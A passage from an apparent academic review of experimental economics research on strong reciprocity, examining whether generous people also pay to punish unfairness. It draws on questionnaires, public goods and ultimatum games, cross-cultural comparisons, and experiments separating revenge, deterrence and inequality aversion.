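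The correlation between self-reported helping and punishing was 0.33, which is far above 0.002 and is what strong reciprocity would lead us to expect. The wording may explain part of the difference. Questions about negative reciprocity are usually about revenge for wrongs done to oneself, whereas these statements are about defending a group, which a helpful person can endorse more comfortably.

Moral courage correlated at 0.60 with helping and 0.63 with punishing. Combined with the correlation between helping and punishing, these figures imply that the two correlate at about −0.08 among people with the same level of moral courage. So whatever connects helping and punishing in this questionnaire, they also share it with moral courage. It could be a real readiness to stand up for other people, which would support strong reciprocity, or a tendency to describe oneself as active and principled.

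The games should help to decide between these readings, and 1,843 of the participants also played some. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on self-reported helping had five times the odds of giving anything in the dictator game, and among those who gave, a score that much higher predicted a 40 percent larger amount. Higher self-reported moral courage was associated with roughly double the odds of sending a critical message to a powerful player who had treated others unfairly, even though this put the sender's own payment at risk.

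Self-reported punishing predicted very little. People with high scores were no more likely to punish a free rider in a public goods game, did not spend more on doing so, and were no more likely to turn down $2.90 out of $9.50. They did state a higher minimum acceptable offer, but the correlation was only 0.19. Among people who gave something as dictators, each additional standard deviation of self-reported punishing went with giving about 9 percent less. The correlation of 0.33 therefore reflects how people describe themselves, and there is little reason to think it extends to costly punishment in games.

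The games in these studies also had weaknesses. Some participants knew that the other players were fictitious, and only three of the six studies with games paid people according to their choices. Binder and colleagues also think the questions may be at fault, because punishing one's peers sounds hostile and few people want to admit to it, and because anonymous punishment of this kind may be rare outside the laboratory. People who demanded more as ultimatum responders also gave significantly more as dictators, which doesn't fit a clean separation between punishment and generosity. This would happen if some of them believed in equal splits in either role.

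Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found a similar gap between how people describe themselves and how they act. People who described themselves as more altruistic punished more in the ultimatum game, but the extraordinary altruists in the study neither described themselves as more altruistic nor punished more.

### Could noise hide a link?

A defender of strong reciprocity can reply that games are noisy measures of people and that the noise hides a real link. The standard formula for how far noise shrinks a correlation, an effect called attenuation, is

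observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A measure's reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people, if nothing about them has changed between tests. Binder and colleagues cite figures for economic games of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks and 0.36 over 124 days. The second figure may understate reliability, since some people do change in four months. If the true correlation between generosity and punishment were 0.3, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.36, the observed correlation would be 0.3 × √(0.6 × 0.36), or about 0.14.

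Small studies would usually miss a correlation of 0.14. It takes about 400 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and Blanco and colleagues had 61. The objection is therefore a serious one for their results and for any other null result from a sample of that size. It is much weaker for the studies in New Zealand and the United States, which had about 1,000 people each. With samples that large, a true correlation of 0.3 should have shown up as a string of small positive correlations, but these studies did not find that pattern.

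The correlations between punishment measures strengthen the reply. Even if two measures captured exactly the same trait, noise would limit their observed correlation to √(reliability 1 × reliability 2). In the American sample, punishing the trustee and punishing the investor correlated at 0.43, so their average reliability must be at least 0.43. Giving as dictator and sending money as investor correlated at 0.60, so their average reliability must be at least 0.60. If generosity and punishment had a true correlation of 0.3, the observed correlations should average at least 0.3 × √(0.43 × 0.60), or 0.15. The four actual correlations were 0.03, 0.07, 0.05 and −0.05, which average 0.025.

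This calculation assumes that the errors in the measures are independent, which is doubtful here. People made both punishment decisions about the same trust game, so anyone who misunderstood it, or just felt like using up points, could have done so both times, which would inflate the 0.43. Correlations between different punishment games are more reliable evidence. Rejecting an ultimatum offer is a very different task from buying deductions, yet Chierchia and colleagues' loadings imply that it correlates at about 0.50 with second-party punishment and 0.43 with third-party punishment.

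Another way to deal with noise is to estimate the correlation between the factors themselves, since each factor reflects what several games have in common and leaves out much of the error in any one of them. This should reveal a positive link if noise were hiding one. *Cooperative phenotype predicts economic conservatism, policy views, and political party support*, an earlier analysis of the New Zealand study with 926 participants, reported a correlation of −0.20 between the cooperation and punishment factors.

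Punishment and generosity may appear uncorrelated because the samples mix different kinds of punishers, while noise is not a good explanation. Factor analysis works from ordinary correlations, so it cannot detect a U-shaped pattern like the one Brañas-Garza and colleagues found. If fair-minded and spiteful punishers roughly cancel out, punishment will form its own factor even though it is related to generosity in both groups. A single punishment factor can also hide differences between kinds of punishment. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, a 2017 study of 453 people, found that third-party punishers were unusually generous, but Chapman and colleagues saw almost no sign of this among 1,000 Americans.

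## Who punishes in public goods experiments

In public goods games, the players who contribute most usually do most of the punishing, which once looked like the best evidence that cooperators are also punishers. In a typical result, *The cost of noise* (2022) reports that players who contributed more did less antisocial punishment and more prosocial punishment. Prosocial punishment usually means punishing people who contributed less than oneself.

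This pattern could appear even if willing cooperators were no more inclined to punish than anyone else, because contributions also reflect fear of punishment and expectations about others. The definitions also create some correlation. A player who contributes all 20 tokens can punish almost anyone prosocially, but a player who contributes nothing cannot punish prosocially at all, because nobody can contribute less. If she punishes another free rider, that counts as antisocial.

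### Sorting people before they can punish

Weber and colleagues avoided the first problem by measuring willingness to cooperate before anyone could punish. They recruited 184 students in Nottingham to play the usual four-person game with 20 tokens each. Each student filled in a schedule stating how much she would contribute if the others contributed an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member's schedule determined her real contribution, so the answers could cost money. Because each line of the schedule fixed what the others contributed and nobody could punish, a student's answers did not depend on her expectations about the others or on fear of punishment.

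About 49 percent were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. Another 27 percent were free riders, who contributed nothing regardless of what others gave. Weber and colleagues left out the rest, who fitted neither description.

The students then joined new groups, without learning how the first game had ended, and played once more. In sessions without punishment, people behaved as their schedules predicted, with free riders contributing 1.85 tokens on average and conditional cooperators 7.39. In the other sessions, players could pay one unit of money to destroy two of another member's. Free riders now contributed almost as much as conditional cooperators, presumably because they feared punishment. Free riders also punished people who contributed less than they did, although nobody would meet again and punishing could not earn them money.

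A second study, with 272 participants, varied the price of punishment. After everyone had contributed, a random draw decided whether each unit a player spent would destroy three units or one. This table shows the average spending on prosocial punishment and the share of people who punished at least one lower contributor when they had the chance.

| Units destroyed per unit spent | Spending: conditional cooperators | Spending: free riders | Share punishing: conditional cooperators | Share punishing: free riders |
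|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first study) | 1.14 | 1.38 | 44% | 57% |
| 3 (second study) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 60% | 71% |
| 1 (second study) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 29% | 39% |

None of the differences between the two types is significant, but few free riders had the chance to punish a lower contributor. The published percentages and test statistics imply that there were 7 in the first study, where 57 percent is four people, and 17 and 23 in the two halves of the second. In total, 25 of 47 free riders punished (53 percent), compared with 70 of 157 conditional cooperators (45 percent). The difference of about 9 points has a margin of error of about 16, so free riders may punish slightly less often than conditional cooperators or considerably more often, but they are unlikely to punish much less often.

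In the bottom row of the table, each unit spent on punishment destroys only one unit, so both players lose the same amount and the gap between them does not change. Someone with a high envy parameter (α) and no guilt (β) would contribute nothing unless threatened with punishment, and would punish lower contributors only when each unit spent destroys more than one. Yet free riders and conditional cooperators both spent about half as much at one to one as they did at three to one. Envy in the Fehr–Schmidt sense cannot explain the punishment that remains at one to one.

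Anger might explain why both conditional cooperators and free riders punish. Participants rated how angry each member's contribution made them, on a scale from 1 to 7. In both types, anger rose as the other person's contribution fell further below their own, and angrier people spent more on punishment. Weber and colleagues conclude that "some people are willing to exploit others, but nobody likes being exploited". In the first study, however, when the rest of the group contributed a lot, conditional cooperators became more likely to punish a low contributor and free riders became less likely to. Conditional cooperators may have taken the high contributions as a norm worth enforcing, so the two types may punish for somewhat different reasons.

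### A larger experiment that found a difference

Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, classified 628 people in Bonn with the same kind of schedule and got a different result. To measure punishment, they showed each participant 11 sets of contributions by three other players and asked how much they would deduct from each player. Only one set was real and affected anyone's money, but participants did not know which. The other ten covered the range from low to high contributions. With so many decisions from each participant, the researchers could estimate how that person's deductions changed with the target's contribution.

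Prosocial punishers, who deducted more from those who contributed less, made up 47 percent of people. This classification ignores the punisher's own contribution. Another 40 percent never punished, and under 3 percent were antisocial punishers. Prosocial punishers made up 55 percent of conditional cooperators and 32 percent of free riders.

In Bonn, cooperators punished more, but the link was weak. Among the 512 people who were either conditional cooperators or free riders, the correlation between being a conditional cooperator and being a prosocial punisher was about 0.20, with both treated as yes-or-no traits. More than a third of conditional cooperators never punished.

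The two experiments' results may be compatible. In Bonn, 270 of the 296 prosocial punishers deducted more from others the further those others' contributions fell below their own, with no such increase for contributions above their own. Nobody could contribute less than a free rider who contributed nothing, so that free rider would tend to look like a non-punisher. The Nottingham comparison excluded such people because it covered only those who had contributed more than somebody else. Perhaps free riders are less likely to punish overall because fewer of them contribute, while those who do contribute punish as readily as anyone. Comparing free riders and conditional cooperators who contributed the same amount would test this.

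### Punishing people who contribute

Antisocial punishment was rare in Nottingham and Bonn but common elsewhere. Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools, from Boston to Muscat, play ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment and ten without.

How much people punished free riders varied only modestly between the participant pools (p = 0.059). Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied much more. It was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, followed by Athens and Riyadh. In some pools, people punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free riders.

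Pools with more antisocial punishment had much lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston when punishment was possible, and from 4.9 to 11.5 when it was not. Punishment raised contributions in 11 pools and made no significant difference in the other five.

Antisocial punishment may lower contributions mainly by weakening the incentive to raise them. Someone who expects punishment whatever she contributes has little reason to contribute more, and Herrmann and colleagues found that punished low contributors raised their contributions least in the pools with the most antisocial punishment. Discouraging contributors seems to be a less important route. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?* that in 12 of the 16 pools, receiving antisocial punishment was not associated with lower contributions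 afterwards.

The effect also depends on the game. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran experiments in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common, and found that it undermined cooperation in the standard game. But punishment raised contributions substantially when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received.

Herrmann and colleagues related these differences to surveys of how people in each country judge tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Where the public condemned these more strongly, students punished free riders more and contributors less. Where the rule of law was stronger, there was also less antisocial punishment, but not significantly more punishment of free riders. Sylwester and colleagues note that antisocial punishment is also related to national income, acceptance of hierarchy and the strength of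 ties within social groups. Sixteen participant pools are too few to tell which of these factors matters.

In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2025) reanalysed the data from these cities and found only a weak relationship between contributing and punishing. In many of the cities, high contributors were no more likely to punish than people who contributed nothing. Full contributors punished free riders somewhat more often than free riders punished one another. People who contributed 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to punish full contributors than people who contributed 10 to 19 were. These patterns held everywhere except Riyadh and Muscat. Everyone contributed under threat of punishment, so these results describe contributors, who may not have been willing cooperators. The "antisocial" total does, however, include some punishment of free riders by free riders.

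### Why punish a contributor?

Revenge for earlier punishment explains some antisocial punishment, but it cannot explain all of it. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that it already occurs in the first round, before anyone has been punished. Sylwester and colleagues also describe a one-shot game in which Russian participants engaged in more antisocial punishment than Swiss participants.

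Revenge may still explain some of the differences between societies, because small initial differences could grow as people retaliate. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, compared one-shot games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. They found similar peer punishment in all four, although Istanbul had been among the participant pools with more antisocial punishment in the ten-round game. People in Morocco and Turkey contributed less, mostly because they expected others to contribute less.

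Bryson and colleagues, like Sylwester and colleagues, favour a dominance explanation, in which punishment is an aggressive act that raises the punisher's standing and is more common where rank matters more. Their main argument is indirect. In their evolutionary simulations, antisocial punishment spread only when it brought the punisher some extra benefit, and they suppose that this benefit is status. Nobody can gain status from punishing in an anonymous experiment, so the explanation works only if people bring to the experiment a habit they inherited or learned elsewhere.

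A related idea is that people punish contributors to end up with more money than them. Sylwester and colleagues review mixed evidence on the price of punishing. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared when each unit spent destroyed only one unit of the target's money, as this idea predicts. Among Dutch speakers, it made up 28 percent of all punishment when punishing was cheap, but still 13 percent when the punisher lost three times as much as the target. In a third experiment, players could only send messages of disapproval, and they did not direct these at high contributors. Antisocial punishers there seem to have wanted to reduce the target's money rather than express disapproval.

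*Punishment as a Means of Competition* (Paál and Bereczkei, 2015) gave 80 participants fixed prizes according to their final rank and let them see how much each player had accumulated. How much a player punished was unrelated to her contributions or to the punishment she had just received. In the last two rounds, players who had fallen behind punished more. Contributions did not recover after punishment became available. The experiment shows that people will use punishment to compete when prizes depend on rank. It is weaker evidence that they value rank itself, because reducing a rival's total could win them a bigger prize.

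Money cannot explain every case. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues found in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) that some ultimatum game responders in 6 of 14 non-student populations rejected offers of more than half. A responder who rejects $70 out of $100 leaves both players with nothing, when accepting would have put her $40 ahead of the proposer, who would have kept $30. Sylwester and colleagues suggest that people in gift-giving cultures reject such offers to avoid a debt that would place them below the giver.

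People might also punish whatever is unusual, in which case they would punish contributors wherever most people free ride. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 500 people each (*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, 2024). Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a series of computer-controlled partners and could then pay to punish each one. The partners cooperated in 60 percent of rounds for one group and 40 percent for the other, and participants knew in advance which choice would be more common.

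Defectors punished cooperators slightly less when most partners defected, whereas they should have punished them more if people punish to enforce conformity. Cooperators were also far more likely to punish a defector when defection was rare than defectors were to punish a cooperator when cooperation was rare. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that a cooperative partner embarrasses a defector, especially when most people cooperate. The majority was only 60 percent, though, and they acknowledge that the pressure to conform may be stronger in groups than in pairs.

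Defectors in these experiments also punished other defectors, and did so more when cooperation was common. Like the free riders in Nottingham, they spent money to punish behaviour they were inclined to themselves.

### Generous societies and generous people

Comparisons between societies seem to support strong reciprocity. Henrich and colleagues ran games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and residents of Missouri, with stakes of one day's local wage. In the third-party game, about 28 percent of observers among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia paid to punish a dictator who gave nothing, compared with more than 90 percent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

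The researchers recorded each observer's threshold, the smallest transfer the observer would leave unpunished, and compared each population's average threshold with what its members gave in an ordinary dictator game. Where the average threshold was 10 percentage points higher, dictators gave 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points more, depending on the method of analysis. None of the three confidence intervals included zero, but the comparison covered only about 13 populations.

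This is consistent with the weak or absent correlations between individuals. Suppose four people in each of two villages play a dictator game with $10, and in another game they can pay to punish a stingy stranger.

| | Village A: gives | Village A: spends on punishing | Village B: gives | Village B: spends on punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | $1 | $0 | $3 | $2 |
| Second person | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
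| Third person | $3 | $0 | $5 | $2 |
| Fourth person | $3 | $2 | $5 | $4 |
| Average | $2 | $1 | $4 | $3 |

Within each village, the correlation between giving and punishing is zero. In Village A, people who give $1 spend an average of $1 on punishing, and so do people who give $3. But people in Village B give more and punish more, on average, than people in Village A. Pooling all eight people therefore produces a correlation of 0.5, which comes entirely from the difference between the villages. A positive correlation in a sample that spans several societies is thus weak evidence that generous individuals punish, unless the analysis compares people with others in their own society.

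Real societies could come to resemble these villages if people, including those who would never punish, learn to share wherever observers punish stinginess. Henrich and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which punishment keeps local norms of fairness stable and people adopt the norms of the place where they live. This explanation requires some people to punish, but they need not be the generous ones. Some third feature of a society could also increase both sharing and punishment.

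How punishment relates to generosity and cooperation across societies also depends on whom people punish. Populations that punish stingy dictators more are more generous, but the participant pools in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment that punished contributors more contributed less. Even in the comparison by Henrich and colleagues, most of the variation in observers' thresholds for punishing was between people in the same society, and only 38 percent was between populations.

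## Experiments that separate the motives for punishing

A contributor who pays to punish a free rider may want to deter him from doing it again, make him suffer for what he did, narrow the gap between their earnings, or express anger or disapproval. In an ordinary public goods game, all four motives lead to the same deduction from his earnings, but they have different implications for generosity. Deterrence benefits the people the free rider meets next, so we might expect someone who punishes for that reason to be generous in other ways, while someone who wants revenge need not be.

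Experimenters separate the motives by changing the game so that one or more of them no longer gives people a reason to punish. This table shows whether a person with only one motive would still punish or reject.

| Change to the game | Deterrence | Retribution | Reducing inequality | Expressing disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target never learns of the punishment | No | Yes | Yes | Only if a private gesture is enough |
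| A computer chose the unfair outcome | No | No | Yes | No |
| Each dollar spent destroys only one dollar (two players) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief ends up no richer than the victim | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejecting an offer costs only the responder | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rejecting costs only the responder, and the proposer never hears of it | No | No | No | Only if a private gesture is enough |
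| The responder can send a message as well as reject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less often |

### Punishment that stays secret

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) removed deterrence as a motive by hiding the punishment from its target. In the experiment, 111 men in Zurich each played 54 one-shot trust games. In each game, the participant and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, who sent back 0, 25 or 50 percent of the multiplied amount. The participant then got another 5 francs, and every 10 centimes he spent on punishment took 20 from the trustee.

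When punishment was open, the trustee learned from a letter how much he had lost to it. When it was hidden, he wasn't told about the loss, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much the others had entrusted to him.

When the punishment was hidden, the men still spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing fair ones. The effect size (Cohen's d, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large) was 0.74, compared with 0.99 for open punishment. The men were also more likely to punish openly than secretly. The extra open punishment may have been meant as a deterrent, but Crockett and colleagues point out that the men may also have wanted the trustee to feel bad about being punished.

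Inequality could also explain hidden punishment, since a trustee who returns nothing is richer. So in some games, a computer decided how much the trustee returned. The men spent significantly less on hidden punishment when the computer had kept the money than when the trustee had, so much of their punishment was a response to the trustee's choice.

The men also punished secretly when the trustee had cheated the bystander instead of them, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.017 for whether they punished and 0.052 for how much they spent). Retribution was stronger when they were the victims. The extra punishment in the open condition was no greater for victims than for observers.

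When asked afterwards about their reasons, the men rated retribution 1.75 out of 5 on average and deterrence 3.06. Their deterrence ratings correlated at 0.42 with how much more they spent on open than on hidden punishment of trustees who returned nothing. Their retribution ratings barely correlated (0.02) with the behavioural measure of retribution. Either people don't recognise the wish for revenge in themselves or they don't like to admit it, which is another reason to be careful with questionnaires about negative reciprocity.

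A person who punishes in a one-shot game may hope that the target will treat the next stranger better. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* therefore questions the common inference that such punishment is retribution because the players will never meet again. Only punishment hidden from the target rules out this motive.

Deterrence does matter when people expect to meet again. In *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2021) had 199 people in Japan play ten rounds with a proposer who usually offered 200 of 1,000 coins. The proposer was actually a computer program. Participants who believed the proposer had fixed all ten offers in advance rejected offers less often than those who thought they could influence later ones.

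### Rejecting at one's own expense

The impunity game removes retribution and inequality reduction, as well as deterrence, as motives for rejecting an offer. If a responder turns down $2 out of $10, she gets nothing and the proposer keeps his $8, so the gap between them grows from $6 to $8. In a private impunity game, he doesn't learn that she refused.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was about the same in the private version of the impunity game. They propose that anger or moral disgust commits people to refusing unfair treatment whatever the immediate consequences. This commitment can benefit people over time by giving them a reputation for not accepting bad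 deals.

If these rates are typical, roughly half of ultimatum rejections might have happened even if they hurt only the responder. Later experiments give mixed evidence on how typical they are. In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) asked online participants in the United States for the smallest share of 10 cents they would accept. The average was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game (819 people) and 3.08 cents in a private impunity game (723 people). About 49 percent demanded exactly half in the ultimatum game, compared with 32 percent in the impunity game. Participants had little money to lose by holding out for half, since refusing a smaller offer cost them at most 4 cents.

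Rejections in the impunity game were much rarer in an experiment with 156 students in Utrecht (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues 2023, *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*). Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split without knowing whether a rejection would cost them anything, which kept offers equally unfair in both games. Proposers who know they will lose nothing may make so many low offers that responders come to expect them. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

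Responders reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they rejected less, although they rated their anger only after all 48 rounds. Sensors on the muscles used for frowning picked up a slight response to unfair offers, but frowning did not predict who would reject. Anger therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make most people reject an offer when only they would lose by rejecting it.

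We don't know why the rejection rate was 6.5 percent in Utrecht and 30 to 40 percent in Yamagishi's experiments. Yamagishi's team blamed an earlier low rate on instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but the Utrecht instructions used them. All three teams agree that people demand more, or reject more, when rejection costs the proposer something. But we can't tell from that difference whether responders want to hurt the proposer or to narrow the gap between their payoffs.

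### Sending a message instead

If people punish to express disapproval, giving them another way to express it should reduce punishment. Responders reject fewer low offers when they can send the proposer a message. Crockett and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment of this kind, by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser, as evidence that telling people they have broken a norm can substitute for taking their money.

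A message may itself be a punishment. Crockett and colleagues cite two studies in which dictators gave more when they expected a written message from the recipient, presumably to avoid being told off. In a 2017 experiment that Tham and colleagues describe, responders who could tell the experimenter, but not the proposer, how they felt accepted unfair offers only slightly more often, so expressing anger may not help much unless the offender hears it.

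### Falling behind without a wrongdoer

The opposite approach keeps the inequality and removes the wrongdoing. In 2007, Christopher Dawes and colleagues gave random incomes to the members of four-person groups and let everyone pay to lower or raise the others' incomes. Participants lowered the highest incomes most and raised the lowest incomes most. Nobody had done anything wrong, so neither retribution nor deterrence can explain the reductions.

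Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, cite a follow-up in which people who reduced high incomes in the random-income game were also more likely to punish free riders in a public goods game. Some punishment of free riders may therefore be a reaction to their higher earnings. People who dislike inequality could give as well as deduct in the random-income game, so punishers with this motive might well be generous. Someone who only minds having less than others would pay for deductions but never for gifts.

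The random-income game cannot measure revenge, because players have nothing to avenge. Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment therefore used theft. One player could take 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to destroy 30 cents of the first player's money. The victim always had 50 cents after a theft, but the thief's total depended on how much he had started with.

| | Before the theft: victim, thief | After the theft | After punishment |
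|---|---|---|---|
| Thief still poorer | 70¢, 10¢ | 50¢, 30¢ | 40¢, 0¢ |
| Thief catches up | 70¢, 30¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 40¢, 20¢ |
| Thief gets ahead | 70¢, 70¢ | 50¢, 90¢ | 40¢, 60¢ |

Across all three versions, 24.4 percent of people punished a thief and 11.7 percent punished a partner who had not stolen. But theft made punishment significantly more likely only when it left the victim with less than the thief. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish because of inequality rather than the loss itself. They had only 280 potential punishers in six conditions, about 47 in each, so they could easily have missed a moderate desire for revenge.

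A much larger follow-up found that revenge matters too. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, had 2,456 potential punishers and varied the price of punishment. These are the shares who punished:

| Cents destroyed per cent spent | No theft | Theft, victim not behind | Theft, victim behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 19% | 34% |
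| 1 | 3% | 6% | 10% |

In the top row, theft alone raised punishment by 15 percentage points, and falling behind the thief added another 15. A general wish to get ahead of the other player can't explain the first increase, because people with that wish would also have punished partners who hadn't stolen. Players who had fallen behind most often chose the exact deduction that would make the two players equal, while those who had not fallen behind most often chose the harshest one available.

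When punishment costs the punisher as much as it takes from the target, it can't change the gap between them, yet people still punished thieves more often than non-thieves. Punishment was much rarer at this price, but that doesn't show that inequality explains the difference, because a vengeful person also gets only a third as much revenge for her money.

In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) used the price of punishment to separate the motives of cooperators and defectors. When punishers could change the gap between their own earnings and the target's, cooperators punished almost only defectors, while defectors also punished cooperators considerably. When punishers could not change the gap, defectors stopped punishing cooperators, and cooperators spent even more on punishing defectors. They conclude that retaliation is the main motive for punishing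 unfair behaviour.

This evidence suggests that defectors punish cooperators to improve their relative position. Defectors can also retaliate, since the free riders in Weber and colleagues' experiment still punished lower contributors when each unit they spent destroyed only one of the target's, which left the gap between them unchanged.

Bone and Raihani point out that, in three-player games, there is a gap in the argument that inequality plays no part in one-to-one punishment. Suppose two cooperators have 10 points each and a defector has 20. If one cooperator spends 3 points to destroy 3 of the defector's, the totals become 7, 10 and 17. The punisher is still 10 points behind the defector, but the three incomes are less spread out overall. Two-player games such as Bone and Raihani's do not have this problem.

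### Generous third-party punishers in a Tokyo suburb

None of these experiments shows whether people with different motives for punishing also differ in generosity. In the 2017 study mentioned earlier, *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi's team tried to find out by comparing people who punish on their own behalf with people who punish as observers. The 453 participants were adults from the suburbs of Tokyo.

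The researchers measured how prosocial each person was with seven one-shot games without punishment: two prisoner's dilemmas, two group dilemmas, two dictator games and the trustee's part in a trust game. They averaged the results into a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As observers, participants could pay to punish dictators who gave away a third or less of 1,500 yen, and each yen they spent took four from the dictator. As ultimatum responders, they could reject similarly low offers.

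The 205 people who punished as observers had an average prosocial score of 0.40, and the other 248 averaged −0.31. People who rejected ultimatum offers had nearly the same average score as those who didn't (0.04 and −0.03). This table divides people by both kinds of punishment. The figure in the bottom right corner was calculated from the published averages.

| | Rejected at least one unfair offer | Rejected none |
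|---|---|---|
| Punished as observer | 0.35 (144 people) | 0.53 (61 people) |
| Did not punish as observer | −0.33 (119 people) | −0.29 (129 people) |

The study's 119 "spiteful punishers" were hardly less prosocial than people who never punished, so their low scores may reflect ordinary selfishness rather than spite. They also expected more satisfaction from exploiting a cooperative partner than people who punished in both games did, but selfishness could explain that too. The data do show that people who punished on behalf of strangers were unusually generous, whether or not they also rejected low offers.

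### What the caudate finding adds

The researchers also scanned participants' brains and found that the left caudate nucleus was larger in people who only rejected offers than in people who punished in both games. The caudate, a structure deep in the brain, helps process rewards, and earlier studies had found it active when people punished unfair partners. The researchers infer that spiteful punishers look forward to seeing their target suffer, whereas altruistic punishers act deliberately to enforce a norm.

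The size of a brain structure is weak evidence for this. The difference was only just significant with each of three standard brain maps (p = 0.035 to 0.044), and the three results are not independent because they come from the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that a larger caudate is more active during punishment. They also suggest that a habit of punishing could enlarge the caudate, which would make the difference a result of the behaviour rather than its cause. Caudate activity does not necessarily mean pleasure either. Crockett and colleagues explain that the striatum, which includes the caudate, sometimes responds to unpleasant outcomes too.

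Caudate size did not differ significantly between people who had rejected an offer and people who had not, as it should have if a large caudate reflected pleasure in punishing. It was also unrelated to the prosocial score.

### Why did the factor studies find no such link?

The Tokyo averages imply a correlation of about 0.35 between punishing as an observer and the prosocial score. This conflicts with the studies in which people played many games. Third-party punishment loaded near zero on Chierchia and colleagues' cooperation factor, and among Chapman and colleagues' 1,000 Americans, punishing a trustee who had cheated someone else correlated at only 0.03 to 0.08 with generous behaviour. Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict, because both the Tokyo and the American samples were large.

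Japanese culture doesn't seem to be the reason either. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) found a correlation of 0.32 between giving as a dictator and punishing stingy dictators as an observer, among 170 people outside Japan. Of the 88 people who punished at all, 85 percent had given at least 40 percent of the money as dictators. That is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because most people in the study were probably about as generous. In the full sample of 340, 28 percent of people gave nothing and the average gift was 34 percent of the money, so those who gave something gave 47 percent on average.

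A willingness to part with small sums of money could explain some of this correlation. Generous people in the study also spent slightly more on punishing dictators who had shared equally (a correlation of 0.19), and it is hard to see that as enforcing fairness. When observers could compensate the victim instead of punishing the dictator, the correlation between generosity and spending was 0.42.

The difference in scoring explains only a small part of the disagreement between the Tokyo and American results. An average over seven games measures generosity more reliably than a choice in one. A typical Tokyo game loaded at about 0.72 on a strong common factor, and the seven-game average would load at about 0.94. A correlation of 0.35 with the average would therefore fall to about 0.27 (0.35 × 0.72 / 0.94) with a single game, which is still far above the American figures.

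The Americans also punished less selectively. About half of those who punished the cheating trustee also punished the investor he had cheated. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 51 percent punished a dictator who gave nothing, but only 14 percent punished one who gave half. We can remove this indiscriminate punishment by standardising both of the American measures and subtracting each person's punishment of the investor from their punishment of the trustee. Chapman and colleagues' published correlations imply that the difference would correlate with the four generous behaviours at −0.02 to 0.11. This adjustment removes only a small part of the disagreement between the studies.

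Who volunteered may matter more. The Tokyo researchers sent brochures to about 180,000 households and got about 1,670 applicants, whereas the American sample was representative of the adult population. People eager to do what they think an experimenter wants might both share and punish stinginess, so sharing and punishing would be correlated in a sample with many such people. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the other factor studies also relied on volunteers.

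Some of the conflict is only about labels. The Tokyo researchers classed the 144 people who punished in both games as altruistic partly because their prosocial scores were high. Those people's rejections might still have come from anger or envy, since generous people can also want revenge. But that possibility doesn't affect the difference between 0.40 and −0.31, which depends only on whether people punished as observers.

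Like most earlier studies, the Tokyo study found no overall link between rejecting ultimatum offers and generosity. Buskens and colleagues did find one in the Utrecht experiment. They measured how much money each responder would give up to benefit another person. The responders they classed as prosocial rejected 46 percent of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27 percent for the individualistic ones. However, there were only about 78 responders, and they took the generosity test after 48 rounds of fair and unfair offers, which may have affected how generous they felt.

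## Harm without provocation and the relation of spite to altruism

People who punish are responding to something the target did, so punishment experiments can't easily show whether some punishers would have hurt the target anyway. Experiments that let people destroy the money of someone who has done nothing to them test this more directly. The results bear on two views of how spite relates to generosity.

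On the single-scale view, spite is altruism with a minus sign. Each person puts some weight w on another person's money:

U = own money + w × other's money

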